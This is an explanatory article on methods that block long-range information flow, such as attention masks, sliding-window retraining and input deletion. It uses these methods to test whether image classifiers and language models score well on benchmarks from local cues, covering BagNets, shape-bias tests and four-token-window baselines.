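# Cutting long-range information flow to test whether AI models reason or rely on local cues

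## What it means to cut information flow in a model

Language models and image classifiers often score well on tests meant to require reasoning over a whole document, picture or problem. They could do so without such reasoning if a few nearby words, a small patch of the picture or the wording of the answer options were enough to find the answer. One way to check is to block information from passing between distant parts of the input, run the test again and compare the two scores. Researchers have done this with image classifiers, language models and the steps that language models write out before they answer.

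Suppose an early page of a long policy report gives 2030 as the deadline for a malaria target. About 3,000 tokens later (tokens are the words and pieces of words that software splits text into for a language model), someone asks the model by what year the target is due, and it answers 2030. The person then deletes the sentence with the date and asks again, and the model still answers 2030.

The example is partly real. *MGAL* (2026), a set of test questions about long documents, describes a model that gave the 2030 malaria date without seeing the document. The date is a well-known public fact that a model can learn in training. When the model was asked how many obstacles a text had listed, again without the text, it answered "many", but the text had listed two. Accuracy measured with the document present does not distinguish questions the model can answer without the document from questions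 that require it. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) names three possible sources of a correct answer: the supplied text, knowledge stored in the model during training, and a guess that is likely even without evidence.

### Local heuristics and intended reasoning

Most of these tests are benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) uses "benchmark" to mean a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. In its example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. The metric checks only the answer, and the designers assume that a model solving these problems reaches it through several steps of mathematics.

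Intended reasoning means using the information that a benchmark's designers meant a correct answer to depend on. A local heuristic is a rule that reaches the answer from nearby or partial information and skips the steps the designers had in mind. Both can get the same score on the benchmark, but their answers differ when the surface of the problem changes. If next year's edition of the policy report moves the malaria deadline from 2030 to 2035, a model that reads the report will answer 2035, while a model that relies on memory will answer 2030 even though the correct date is in its input.

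Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the same thing with a toy network trained to distinguish stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. At least three rules would classify these pictures correctly: using the shape, using the corner, or counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Testing the network on more pictures made the same way can't show which rule it learned. It learned the corners, so it does no better than guessing once the shapes move. They also give a less artificial example, a classifier that recognises cows on grass but misses them on a beach.

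"Shortcut" is a broader term than "local heuristic". Counting the white pixels in an image is a shortcut, but it isn't local because it uses the whole image, so restricting a network to small patches would do little to expose it.

### How information travels inside a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which can be words or parts of words. In an example from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), the name Pietro Mennea is split into the tokens Piet, ro, Men and nea. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and revises these lists layer by layer. In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and then a small network works on each position separately. DeLise and Cromelin (2026) point out in *Thinking Outside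 the Box* that attention is the only operation that mixes information across positions. Controlling attention therefore means controlling all long-range information flow, which is the passing of information between distant parts of an input or distant steps of the model's own reasoning.

The definition comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

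The model computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token it is allowed to use, which gives one score per pair. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, to keep them from growing too large. A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

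An attention mask stops chosen positions from attending to chosen other positions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) represents it as a term M added inside the softmax, giving softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M). M is 0 for a pair that may communicate and minus infinity for a pair that may not. The softmax raises *e* to the power of each score, and *e* to the power of minus infinity is zero, so a forbidden pair gets a weight of exactly zero, and each position's remaining weights sum to one. Ordinary language models already use a causal mask, which stops each token from attending to later tokens.

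The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can take in at one time. Within it, a model with full attention can connect any token to any earlier one. Sliding-window attention narrows this to a fixed number *w* of recent tokens. Token *i* may attend to token *j* only if

i − w < j ≤ i

With a window of *w* = 4, token 10 can attend only to tokens 7, 8, 9 and 10. *You Only Cache Once* (2024) writes this rule as a mask that is 0 inside the window and minus infinity outside.

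The rule limits how far back a token can attend in a single layer, but information can travel further across several layers. After the first layer, the numbers at token 10 may contain information from token 7. In the second layer, token 13 may attend to token 10 and pick up that information. Each layer adds *w* − 1 positions, so DeLise and Cromelin give the greatest possible reach after *L* layers as *L*(*w* − 1). A 24-layer model with a four-token window can reach back 72 tokens, so it cannot use a date 3,000 tokens back. With a 128-token window, the reach is 3,048 tokens, just enough to include the date. This means only that the output can depend on the date, and experiments are needed to determine whether any useful information survives 24 rounds of averaging.

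A narrow window in only some of the layers therefore need not cut long-range information flow. The language model in *InfiX-V1* (2026) has a full-attention layer first and another after every three sliding-window layers, so the input to each sliding-window layer already contains information from the entire preceding text.

Convolutional networks, a common design for image classifiers, pass small filters over a picture. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) defines a unit's receptive field as the region of the input that can affect the unit's value. This region grows with depth, much as the reach of a sliding window does. In a small example from *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a unit after one layer with a two-by-two filter depends on four pixels, and a unit after two such layers depends on nine, in a three-by-three square. A designer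 can therefore limit the size of the patch that any unit responds to by using small filters and few layers.

### Three ways to make a cut

A cut is any intervention that removes or blocks long-range information flow. Researchers can train a new model with the cut in place, mask an already trained model, or delete part of the input.

**Retraining** tests whether a model can learn to do well from local information alone, by training one that never has long-range access. Such a model is a restricted-context baseline, the general name for a model trained or run with only a limited part of the input. The comparison with a full-attention model is more reliable the more closely the two match in other respects. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with sliding windows of several sizes alongside one with full attention. All the models had the same architecture,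 the same number of parameters and the same data in the same order. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each, so that no model was held back by a setting that suited another. A gap in scores between two such models should then come from the window. With a very narrow window, a model has little to go on except what the paper calls "short-range language heuristics".

Retraining is expensive, and its result is more informative about the test than about any model already in use. A large commercial model may answer the same questions by a very different method than a small model that has only ever seen a few words at a time.

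Masking blocks chosen connections in a trained model while it runs, without changing its parameters, to test whether that model depends on those connections when it answers. Geva and colleagues call the technique attention knockout. They choose two positions and a run of neighbouring layers, then set the mask for that pair to minus infinity in every attention head in those layers (a head is one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer). In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) select connections by role, such as all those that lead from an answer option's marker to the tokens of that option's name. Masking changes the model's computation without changing the input text.

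Even when a mask blocks attention between two tokens, information may still pass between them through other tokens. Suppose the malaria date is at token 20 and the model writes its answer at token 3,020. If the mask only stops token 3,020 from attending to token 20, the date can still reach token 500 in an early layer and pass from there to token 3,020 in a later one. To block the date completely, the mask has to keep every later token from attending to it in every layer. DeLise and Cromelin study a similar leak in models that save memory by discarding old tokens as they go. Their prompts give a secret code, continue with filler about trees, roads and weather, and then ask for the code. By then the software has discarded the code itself, but it has kept numbers it computed for later tokens while the model could still attend to the code, and these may preserve it.

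A mask can also hurt a model's performance without hiding any facts the model needed. Language models give a large share of their attention to the first few tokens of a text, even when those tokens are irrelevant. Attention weights must add up to one, so weight that isn't needed elsewhere goes to these tokens, which are called "attention sinks". *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) explains that performance collapses when a sliding window moves past the sinks, and that keeping the first four tokens visible prevents this. A researcher could mistake such a collapse for proof that the model needed distant facts.

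Masking experiments therefore need controls. A positive control is a task known to need long-range communication, so the score must fall if the cut works. A negative control is a task that plainly needs only the last sentence, on which the score should not fall. Khan and colleagues also block other sets of connections for comparison, such as those from a marker to the question.

**Deletion** means removing part of the input and testing how well the answer can be predicted from the rest. When a whole component is removed, such as the question or the image, the result is a partial-input baseline. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) traces the idea to natural language inference, a task in which a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides how they relate, for example whether the premise supports or contradicts the hypothesis. In principle,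 nobody can decide that from the hypothesis alone, so a classifier that is trained only on hypotheses and still beats guessing has found clues in how people wrote them. The term "long-range" applies only loosely here, because the answer should depend on the premise, but the premise may have been right next to the hypothesis.

Deletion requires no access to a model's internals, so it works on commercial systems that accept only text. But deleting words shifts everything after them to a new position, and the resulting prompt may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Masking avoids this problem. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how little preceding text a model needs to predict the next token. They supplied the whole passage each time, masked all but the last part to keep positions intact, and lengthened the unmasked part until the model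 confidently predicted the right token.

Another remedy is to delete the content and keep the layout. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) studied models that predict people's choices in psychology experiments. They first removed the instructions, then replaced what participants saw and the feedback they got with placeholders such as "a shape" or "some points", and finally removed almost everything except the earlier choices. The middle stage distinguishes a model that uses the facts of each trial from one that only follows the recurring sentence pattern.

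### How much of the score survives

The obvious summary, the score after the cut divided by the score before it, is misleading wherever guessing earns marks. Retention corrects for that. It is the share of the above-chance score that survives:

R = (A_cut − c) / (A_full − c)

A_full is the accuracy without the cut, A_cut the accuracy with it, and *c* the chance score.

Suppose a test has four options per question, so guessing gets 25%. A model scores 80% before the cut and 60% after it. The raw ratio is 60/80, or 75%, but guessing alone would earn 25 points of each score. The model scored 55 points above chance before the cut and 35 after it, so R is 35/55, or 64%. The gap between the raw ratio and R grows as the cut lowers the score further. If the cut had reduced the model to guessing, the raw ratio would still be 31%, while R would be zero.

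The correction for chance is standard. *MuseBench* (2026) converts accuracy *a* into (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *c* is 1/K for a question with K options, and *None of the Others* (2025) uses the same expression under the name Cohen's kappa. Dividing the converted score after the cut by the converted score before it cancels the factor 1 − *c* and leaves R, provided every question has the same number of options. Oh and Gobet apply the idea to a model's loss, which measures how little probability the model gave to the actual answer. A model that spreads its probability evenly over *k* options has a loss of ln *k*, so their retention is (ln *k* − loss after the cut) / (ln *k* − loss before it). In both versions, R is 1 when the cut doesn't change performance, negative when the model ends up below chance, and above 1 when the cut improves performance.

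Masking gives A_full and A_cut from the same model, while retraining gives them from two models, so some of the difference may come from random variation in training. The chance score *c* also depends on the mix of correct answers. On a yes-or-no test where 70% of the correct answers are yes, a model that always answers yes scores 70%, and setting *c* at 50% would count 20 of those points as skill.

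R is also unstable when the full score is close to chance. For example, a model might score 30% on a test of 100 four-option questions. R is then 60% if the model scores 28% after the cut but 20% if it scores 26%, so a difference of two correct answers changes R by 40 percentage points.

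## Image classifiers that see only small patches

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) is an early and influential example of cutting long-range information flow by retraining. It introduced BagNets, image models that classify a photograph patch by patch, without using information about how the patches fit together. The patches were 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, in photographs 224 pixels wide. Even a 33-pixel patch covers only about 2% of the picture, too little to hold the outline of most objects. BagNets were trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, such as flamingo, typewriter and tench (a freshwater fish).

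### How a BagNet reaches a decision

The name comes from computer vision before deep learning, when many classifiers treated a picture as a "bag of features", an orderless collection of local features (O'Hara and Draper, 2011, *Introduction to the Bag of Features Paradigm for Image Classification and Retrieval*). The idea comes from text search, where a program can compare documents by counting their words and ignoring the order. Image software first grouped patches from many training images into a vocabulary of "visual words", then counted how often each one occurred in a new picture.

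A BagNet also ignores order, but it learns its features with a modern network. Brendel and Bethge started from ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network. Near the top of ResNet-50, a unit's receptive field covers most of the picture, so they replaced most of the three-by-three filters with one-by-one filters, which process a single position at a time and don't widen the field. The few remaining three-by-three filters set the patch width, *q*.

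For each patch of *q* × *q* pixels, the network computes a list of 2,048 numbers. A linear classifier turns that list into 1,000 scores, one per class, which represent the evidence for each class in that patch alone. The network then averages each class's scores over the whole picture, and a softmax converts the averages into probabilities. The evidence for class *c* is therefore

ℓ_c = (1/N) Σ_p w_c · f(p)

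where f(p) is the list of numbers for patch *p*, w_c is the list of weights for class *c*, and N is the number of patches. The position of a patch appears nowhere in the formula, so the same patches in any other order would give the same answer. A patch's contribution doesn't depend on the other patches either. As Brendel and Bethge point out, a picture of five loose wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of an actual bicycle.

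### How much of ImageNet the patches can solve

With 17-pixel patches, BagNet reached 80.5% top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's five best guesses. That is about the level of AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep learning boom in computer vision. With 33-pixel patches it reached 87.6%. The best older bag-of-features system had reached about 75%. An ordinary ResNet-50 with a simple training recipe reaches 92.9%, according to PyTorch, the software library that Brendel and Bethge used. Five random guesses among 1,000 classes succeed 0.5% of the time, so BagNet retains 94% of ResNet-50's above-chance accuracy with 33-pixel patches and 87% with 17-pixel patches.

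Small-patch models retain less of ResNet-50's accuracy when only the first guess counts (top-1 accuracy). *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) gives top-1 accuracy of 61.3% for 33-pixel patches and 41.4% for 9-pixel patches. These are 80% and 54% of PyTorch's figure for ResNet-50, 76.1%. Small patches are often enough to narrow a photograph down to five classes, but less often enough to pick the right one.

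A BagNet adds up the evidence from each patch, so Brendel and Bethge could see exactly which patches had decided each answer. The network often identified a tench by fingers in front of a greenish background. People who catch a tench tend to hold it up for the camera, so fingers predict the class very well. The network recognised grooms by the place where the suit meets the neck, and book jackets by their lettering, so it mistook other text, such as the writing on T-shirts, for book covers. It labelled one picture of a cleaver "granny smith" because the edges of some sliced cucumber looked like a green apple.

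A high ImageNet score is therefore weak evidence that a network recognises whole objects. Brendel and Bethge suggested using BagNets to check new tests in the same way, because the score at each patch size is a lower bound on what a model can achieve from local information of that size. BagNets still need the image, whereas models can answer some visual benchmarks without one.

### Do ordinary networks work the same way?

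Brendel and Bethge argued from several kinds of evidence that ordinary networks behave much like BagNets, although ResNet-50 could in principle reach its 92.9% accuracy in a very different way.

The simplest comparison correlates BagNets' logits (the raw class scores before the softmax) with those of VGG-16, a popular older network. The correlation was 0.70 for 9-pixel patches, 0.79 for 17-pixel patches and 0.88 for 33-pixel patches. The researchers rightly treated this as only a first hint, since any two accurate classifiers will tend to give high scores to the same classes.

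The scrambling test checks more directly whether a network only tallies local features. Such a network should still recognise a picture after its parts have moved around. Cutting up the picture and shuffling the pieces would create new edges, so the test used a texture synthesis algorithm, which generates a new image with nearly the same local statistics but a different layout. VGG-16 classified 90.1% of the original pictures correctly and 79.4% of the scrambled ones, which people find much harder to recognise. The algorithm does not work for ResNets or the similar DenseNets, for reasons that were not fully understood at the time, so the result covers only the VGG family.

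A third test, which does extend to other networks, checks whether distant parts of a picture affect the decision independently. For a BagNet,

ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + Σᵢ δᵢ) = Σᵢ [ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δᵢ)]

Here ℓ(x) is the evidence for a class in picture *x*, and each δᵢ is a change to one patch, in this case painting it over with its average colour. The left side is the evidence lost when all the chosen patches are painted over together. The right side is the sum of the losses when each is painted over alone. The two sides are equal for a BagNet if the changes are more than *q* pixels apart, because no patch the network uses then contains two of them.

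Suppose that painting over either wheel of a bicycle lowers a network's evidence for "bicycle" by three points. If the wheels count independently, painting over both lowers it by six. If one visible wheel is enough, painting over either might change nothing, while painting over both lowers the evidence by six points. The combined effect then no longer equals the sum of the separate effects.

Brendel and Bethge masked every second patch in every second row, about a quarter of the image. They measured how closely the effect of masking all these patches at once correlated with the sum of the effects of masking each one alone. In VGG-16, they found few interactions between parts of the image more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction.

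They also used the BagNets to choose which parts of a picture to hide from other networks. When a BagNet that sees 17-pixel patches chose the 100 most important eight-pixel squares, about 13% of the picture, hiding them cut ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class to 0.26. The best of four standard methods that analyse ResNet-50 itself lowered it only to 0.38. So the two networks rely on many of the same places. Deeper networks were again less affected, and ResNet-152's average probability was still 0.37 when the same BagNet chose the squares.

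Brendel and Bethge concluded that deep networks had improved on the old bag-of-features systems mostly through "better fine-tuning" rather than a different strategy. That fits VGG-16 well but the stronger networks less well, since Brendel and Bethge's measurements show that higher-scoring networks depended more on combinations of distant parts. This doesn't weaken the result about ImageNet, which rests on the BagNets' own scores.

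### Texture, local shape and global shape in newer models

The best current vision models use the arrangement of distant parts of an image far more than ResNet-50 does. How much they use it depends heavily on their training and on the kind of image.

Much of the research has asked a slightly different question, whether networks prefer texture or shape. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues, including Brendel and Bethge, published a test made of pictures with the shape of one class and the texture of another, such as a boat covered in the texture of a chair. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) gives the usual score:

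shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

N_shape is the number of pictures the model classifies by shape, and N_texture is the number it classifies by texture. Convolutional networks mostly classified the pictures by texture, while people mostly used shape. On similar pictures, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard vision encoders still mainly followed texture, but language guidance during training moved them markedly towards shape.

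The shape bias score has serious faults, however. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, note that a model with 8% accuracy on shapes and 2% on textures gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. A model can also raise its score by getting worse at textures. Using cleaner pictures and a measure that covers all the classes, they measured ResNet-50's preference for texture at 0.49, which is almost neutral, compared with 0.77 on the older test. The larger models OpenCLIP and DINOv2 preferred shape on the new test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, also point out that the original pictures had texture on the background as well as the object, and that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that were silhouettes.

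Texture also differs from local information. A flamingo's beak is a shape, but it can fit inside a 33-pixel patch, so a network could ignore texture and still work like a BagNet. Burgert and colleagues tried to separate the two by removing one kind of information at a time from pictures in 16 everyday categories. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away the texture. It kept 83% when they cut the picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a six-by-six grid. People and CLIP, a model that learns from pictures paired with text, both kept 76% on the six-by-six grid, and a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62%.

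They conclude that the older networks depended mainly on local shape, which supports Brendel and Bethge more than the paper's title suggests. A network relying on local features can still do this badly when the pieces move, because shuffling also disrupts most small patches. The six-by-six grid has pieces about 37 pixels wide, and only about 2% of all possible 33-pixel windows in the shuffled picture fall inside a single piece. The rest contain a false edge, so even a BagNet would have trouble. Some modern training recipes include distortions similar to shuffling, which may account for part of the improvement.

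The cues a classifier relies on also depend on the type of image. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 relied more on colour when trained on medical images and more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite images, where a field or a housing estate has no characteristic outline.

Doshi and colleagues avoided the problem of false edges. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one object in one arrangement and a different object when rearranged, for example a wolf and an elephant. A model gets credit only if it names both objects. With nine categories, guessing succeeds about 1% of the time. BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so the pieces and the seams between them reveal very little, which makes the task a good positive control.

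ResNet-50 did only somewhat better, at 16.7%. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, a transformer of the same size that learns from pictures and captions, scored 77.8%. The two transformers had nearly identical top-1 accuracies on ImageNet, at 76.4% and 75.0%. Models with nearly the same benchmark score can therefore differ by more than 50 points in their ability to use the arrangement of parts, a possibility the BagNet result had raised.

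They then applied an attention mask to DINOv2, a transformer trained on unlabeled pictures, which had scored 61.1% on the anagrams. DINOv2 divides each picture into a 16-by-16 grid. When each square could attend only to squares one or two steps away, the score collapsed, most of all when the mask was in a middle layer. The score hardly changed when each square could attend only to squares further away. However, the first mask blocked far more connections, since a square has at most 13 squares within two steps, itself included, and more than 240 beyond them. That probably doesn't fully explain the collapse, because the same kind of mask did less harm to the transformer that scored 23.6%.

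Evidence from inside other transformers supports the same conclusion. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) covers 25 models. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's internal numbers to tell whether a patch belonged to the main object or the background. For most models, the classifier still worked after the researchers randomly replaced all the textures in the images, though its accuracy tended to fall more for models trained only to recognise objects. This shows that the information is present in the model, but not whether the model uses it to name the object.

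The newest comparisons with people give mixed results. In *Semantic Apertures*, Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou (2026) first reduced photographs to black outlines and internal edges on a grey background. ResNet-50 named 32.2% of the objects, and SigLIP2, a newer version of SigLIP, named 65.1%. They then made the shapes into clear openings in a fogged mirror, with an unrelated scene showing through. Given ten options, GPT-6 Luna identified 51.6% of the objects, people 69.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 79.3%. In a step-by-step test of the image classifiers, most of the drop in accuracy came when the fog was added, before any competing scene appeared, so low contrast may matter as much as difficulty with shape. Unlike the anagrams, an outline can also contain a local part that gives the object away.

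*GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap on 12 kinds of picture in which the viewer has to assemble a hidden word, animal or face from scattered cues. The 11 models averaged 18.7%, and the seven human participants averaged 66.4%. These models, with GPT-5.5 among the newest, are older than those in the mirror test. They also had to name the target in a free description instead of choosing from ten options. The format doesn't explain the whole gap, because three of the models scored between 18% and 30% on a version of the test where two people averaged 67% on the same questions.

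The average also hides large differences between tasks. On animals drawn in sparse black-and-white contours, the best model scored 88.2% and people 71.4%. On animals drawn with typed characters, GPT-4o recognised 47.4%, while the much newer GPT-5.5 recognised 0.9%.

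## Language models trained with a four-token attention window

The closest equivalent of BagNets for text is a control experiment by von Oswald and colleagues, who trained language models in which each layer's attention covers only a few tokens. They were mainly studying MesaNet, a recurrent network, which carries a fixed-size memory from token to token instead of looking back at all earlier tokens. Researchers usually compare such networks by their average score on a set of common-sense benchmarks. Von Oswald and colleagues included the windowed models to show which of those benchmarks depend on distant text.

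The researchers trained transformers with about 400 million and 1 billion parameters on 15 or 50 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a public collection of mostly web text, in sequences of 2,048 tokens. Some models had full attention, and the others had attention windows of 4, 16, 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens. The windowed models all used a learning rate of 0.001 because they served only as reference points, while the full-attention models used the best rate found in a search. That rate was 0.0008 for the 1-billion-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens, so the difference is probably small, and if anything it put the windowed models at a disadvantage.

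The 1B models trained on 50 billion tokens give the clearest comparison. On eight benchmarks that the researchers labelled local, the four-token model averaged 49.62% and the full-attention model 51.62%. On four that they labelled global, the averages were 31.20% and 45.54%.

Dividing one score by the other gives 96% for the local set and 69% for the global set, which makes both losses look mild. But guessing alone would average 38.54% on the local set and 18.75% on the global set. Retention, the share of the above-chance score that survives, is therefore

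local: (49.62 − 38.54) / (51.62 − 38.54) = 85%

global: (31.20 − 18.75) / (45.54 − 18.75) = 46%

The averages cover very different results on the individual benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Label | Guessing | Four-token window | Full attention | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | local | 50.0% | 70.4% | 72.3% | 91% |
| ARC-Easy | local | 25.0% | 48.2% | 49.4% | 95% |
| SIQA | local | 33.3% | 39.6% | 40.2% | 91% |
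| BoolQ | local | 50.0% | 60.2% | 60.7% | 95% |
| StoryCloze | local | 50.0% | 68.6% | 72.3% | 83% |
| OpenBookQA | local | 25.0% | 32.8% | 35.2% | 76% |
| WinoGrande | local | 50.0% | 52.5% | 54.6% | 54% |
| ARC-Challenge | local | 25.0% | 24.8% | 28.2% | −5% |
| HellaSwag | global | 25.0% | 44.9% | 53.6% | 70% |
| LAMBADA | global | about 0% | 24.6% | 48.9% | 50% |
| RACE-M | global | 25.0% | 28.2% | 42.3% | 18% |
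| RACE-H | global | 25.0% | 27.1% | 37.3% | 17% |

In PIQA, the model chooses which of two ways of doing an everyday task would work. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions. RACE-M and RACE-H come from middle-school and high-school exams in which pupils read a passage and answer questions about it. The four-token model does almost as well as the full model on PIQA and ARC-Easy, but barely better than guessing on RACE-M and RACE-H.

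A narrow window can be enough for PIQA because models like these usually answer by comparing the probabilities they assign to the text of each option. If the options for making tea are "pour the water into the kettle" and "pour the kettle into the water", the second is an unlikely sequence of words regardless of the question.

### Local benchmarks and benchmarks that are too hard

Von Oswald and colleagues checked each benchmark against two conditions, using both model sizes and both amounts of training. The score had to rise as the window grew from 4 to 64 tokens, and no model with a window of 4, 16 or 64 tokens could beat the full-attention model. Benchmarks that met both conditions went into the global set, and the rest went into the local set.

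"Local" is therefore the default label, and a small random fluctuation can be enough for a benchmark to get it. StoryCloze, in which the model picks the right ending for a short story, is a borderline case. No short window beat full attention on it, although one tied. Its score rose with window size in three of the four training settings, and in the fourth it fell by 0.8 points between 16 and 64 tokens. RACE-M dipped by 0.6 points in one setting, but the researchers still counted it as global.

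A benchmark can also fail the conditions because no model of this size can do it. The researchers acknowledge that some of the tests may be "simply too hard such that we end up measuring noise". ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, is one example. The 1B model with full attention scores only 3.2 points above guessing, and the same model trained on 15 billion tokens scores 23.6%, slightly below guessing. On WinoGrande, where the model must choose which of two nouns a sentence refers to, full attention beats guessing by only 4.6 points. Restricting the attention window can't remove much skill from a model that has so little, so the retention figures for these two benchmarks mean almost nothing.

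BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, looks better at 60.7%, but about 62% of the answers in its standard validation set are yes, so a model that always answered yes would beat both the four-token model and the full one. The best BoolQ score of any model in the paper is 62.2%, which only matches always answering yes. The scores also vary erratically with window size, falling from 60.2% at 4 tokens to 53.4% at 16, then rising to 62.2% at 1,024. BoolQ's 95% retention is an artefact of setting the chance score at 50%.

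The result still holds without these three benchmarks. On the remaining five, the four-token model averages 51.9%, the full model 53.9% and guessing 36.7%, so the four-token model retains 89% of the full model's advantage over guessing. PIQA, ARC-Easy and StoryCloze provide most of the evidence, because full attention beats guessing by more than 20 points on each. On those three, the four-token model has most of the skill that the tests measure.

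The result applies to models of this size. The researchers expect the split to change somewhat with larger models or different training data, and a larger model might pass ARC-Challenge by a method that needs more distant text.

### How far a four-token window reaches

A four-token window limits what each layer can attend to, but stacked layers can carry information further. With *L* layers and a window of *w* tokens that includes the current one, the output can depend on *L*(*w* − 1) + 1 tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues used 28 layers for both the 400M and the 1B models, so a four-token window would reach 28 × 3 + 1 = 85 tokens, or about 60 English words. A 16-token window would reach 421 tokens, and a 64-token window 1,765, most of the 2,048-token training sequence. A 256-token window would reach 7,141, more than the full sequence. If the window leaves out the current token, the four-token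 total is 113 instead of 85.

*COBS* (2026), which tests another way of limiting attention, notes that benchmarks such as PIQA, ARC and WinoGrande are only tens to hundreds of tokens long. Many of their questions fit within 85 tokens. A high score on PIQA therefore shows that the model did not need to connect distant words directly. It does not show that four tokens are enough to answer, or that the model ignored the question.

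The results on RACE fit this account. Its passages usually run to a few hundred words, so much of the text is beyond the four-token model's reach. The 1B model's score on RACE-M barely rises when the window grows from 4 to 16 tokens, from 28.2% to 28.7%, then jumps to 38.4% at 64 tokens.

Information within a windowed model's reach may still not get through to its prediction. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and its passages average 78 tokens, so a typical one fits within the four-token model's reach. Yet after training on 15 billion tokens, that model scored only 8.5%, or 19% of the full model's score. After 50 billion, it scored 24.6%, or 50% of the full model's score. It may have learned to pass more information along, or to guess better from the last few words. In either case, a windowed model's score is a lower bound on what can be achieved with local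 information, as it was for BagNets.

Six recall tests, in which the model has to find a stated fact in a text and repeat it, served as positive controls. The chance score on these is about zero. The full 1B model averaged 52.3%, and the four-token model averaged 11.9%, or 23% of the full model's score. Models with wider windows scored 18.2%, 26.7%, 33.2% and 40.8%. The 1,024-token model scored slightly higher than the full model on two tests, with 47.7% against 46.9% on SQuAD (questions about encyclopedia passages) and 30.0% against 27.4% on DROP (also questions about passages). The researchers found that the facts in SQuAD mostly lie within the last 1,000 tokens.

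There is a mathematical argument that information fades quickly on its way through stacked windows. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* puts the effective reach at about one window, whatever the number of layers. *LT2* (2026), a study of transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, gives a version of the derivation. A layer does not replace a token's numbers. It keeps most of them and adds a smaller contribution from attention. If the share it keeps is α, typically between 0.9 and 0.99, then each hop from one token to another multiplies the surviving influence by 1 − α. Information from *d* tokens back needs at least *d/w* hops, rounded up, so its influence is at most

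P(d) ≤ C (1 − α)^⌈d/w⌉

where C is a constant. With α = 0.9 and a four-token window, three hops shrink this bound by a factor of 1,000.

The derivation assumes that attention spreads its weight evenly over the window. A trained model can put nearly all the weight on one useful token, and later layers may be able to read a very small signal. DeLise and Cromelin used the secret-code prompts described earlier to measure how much information gets through in practice. Their software kept numbers for only the latest 512 tokens, and the model had to choose among four codes, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Just after the code had become inaccessible, Muse Glimmer, a 30B model from Meta, still chose correctly 100% of the time, Mistral 7B 97%, Llama 3.1 8B 82%, and the smallest Qwen model 32%.

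In a harder version, the instruction specifying which code to remember came at least 512 tokens before the code, and the code then moved 32 to 256 tokens out of range. Muse Glimmer still averaged 63% and Mistral 40%, while the other three models stayed close to guessing. Muse Glimmer and Mistral are the only two of the five with sliding windows in their published designs. This suggests models can learn to pass information along when their training requires it, although the five models differ in many other ways.

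A narrow window also blocks little distant information if the model has another route for it. *Short Window Attention Enables Long-Term Memorization* describes a network that alternates windowed attention with recurrent layers. Larger windows did not improve its performance on long texts, because shorter windows led the recurrent layers to remember more. The window controls in the MesaNet paper avoid this problem because their models have no recurrent or full-attention layers.

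### Why average prediction scores hide the loss

Before testing a language model on benchmarks, researchers usually measure how well it predicts ordinary text. The standard measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 12 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 12 equally likely tokens.

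Perplexity is a poor guide to whether a model uses distant text. Von Oswald and colleagues trained 400M models on 50 billion tokens. On held-out SlimPajama text, the model with a 1,024-token window had a perplexity of 12.52, about 1% higher than the 12.40 of the model with full attention. But on FDA, a recall test in which the model extracts facts from documents filed with the US Food and Drug Administration, the windowed model scored 22.6% and the full model 75.9%. These documents average about 2,000 tokens, and most of the facts are near the beginning.

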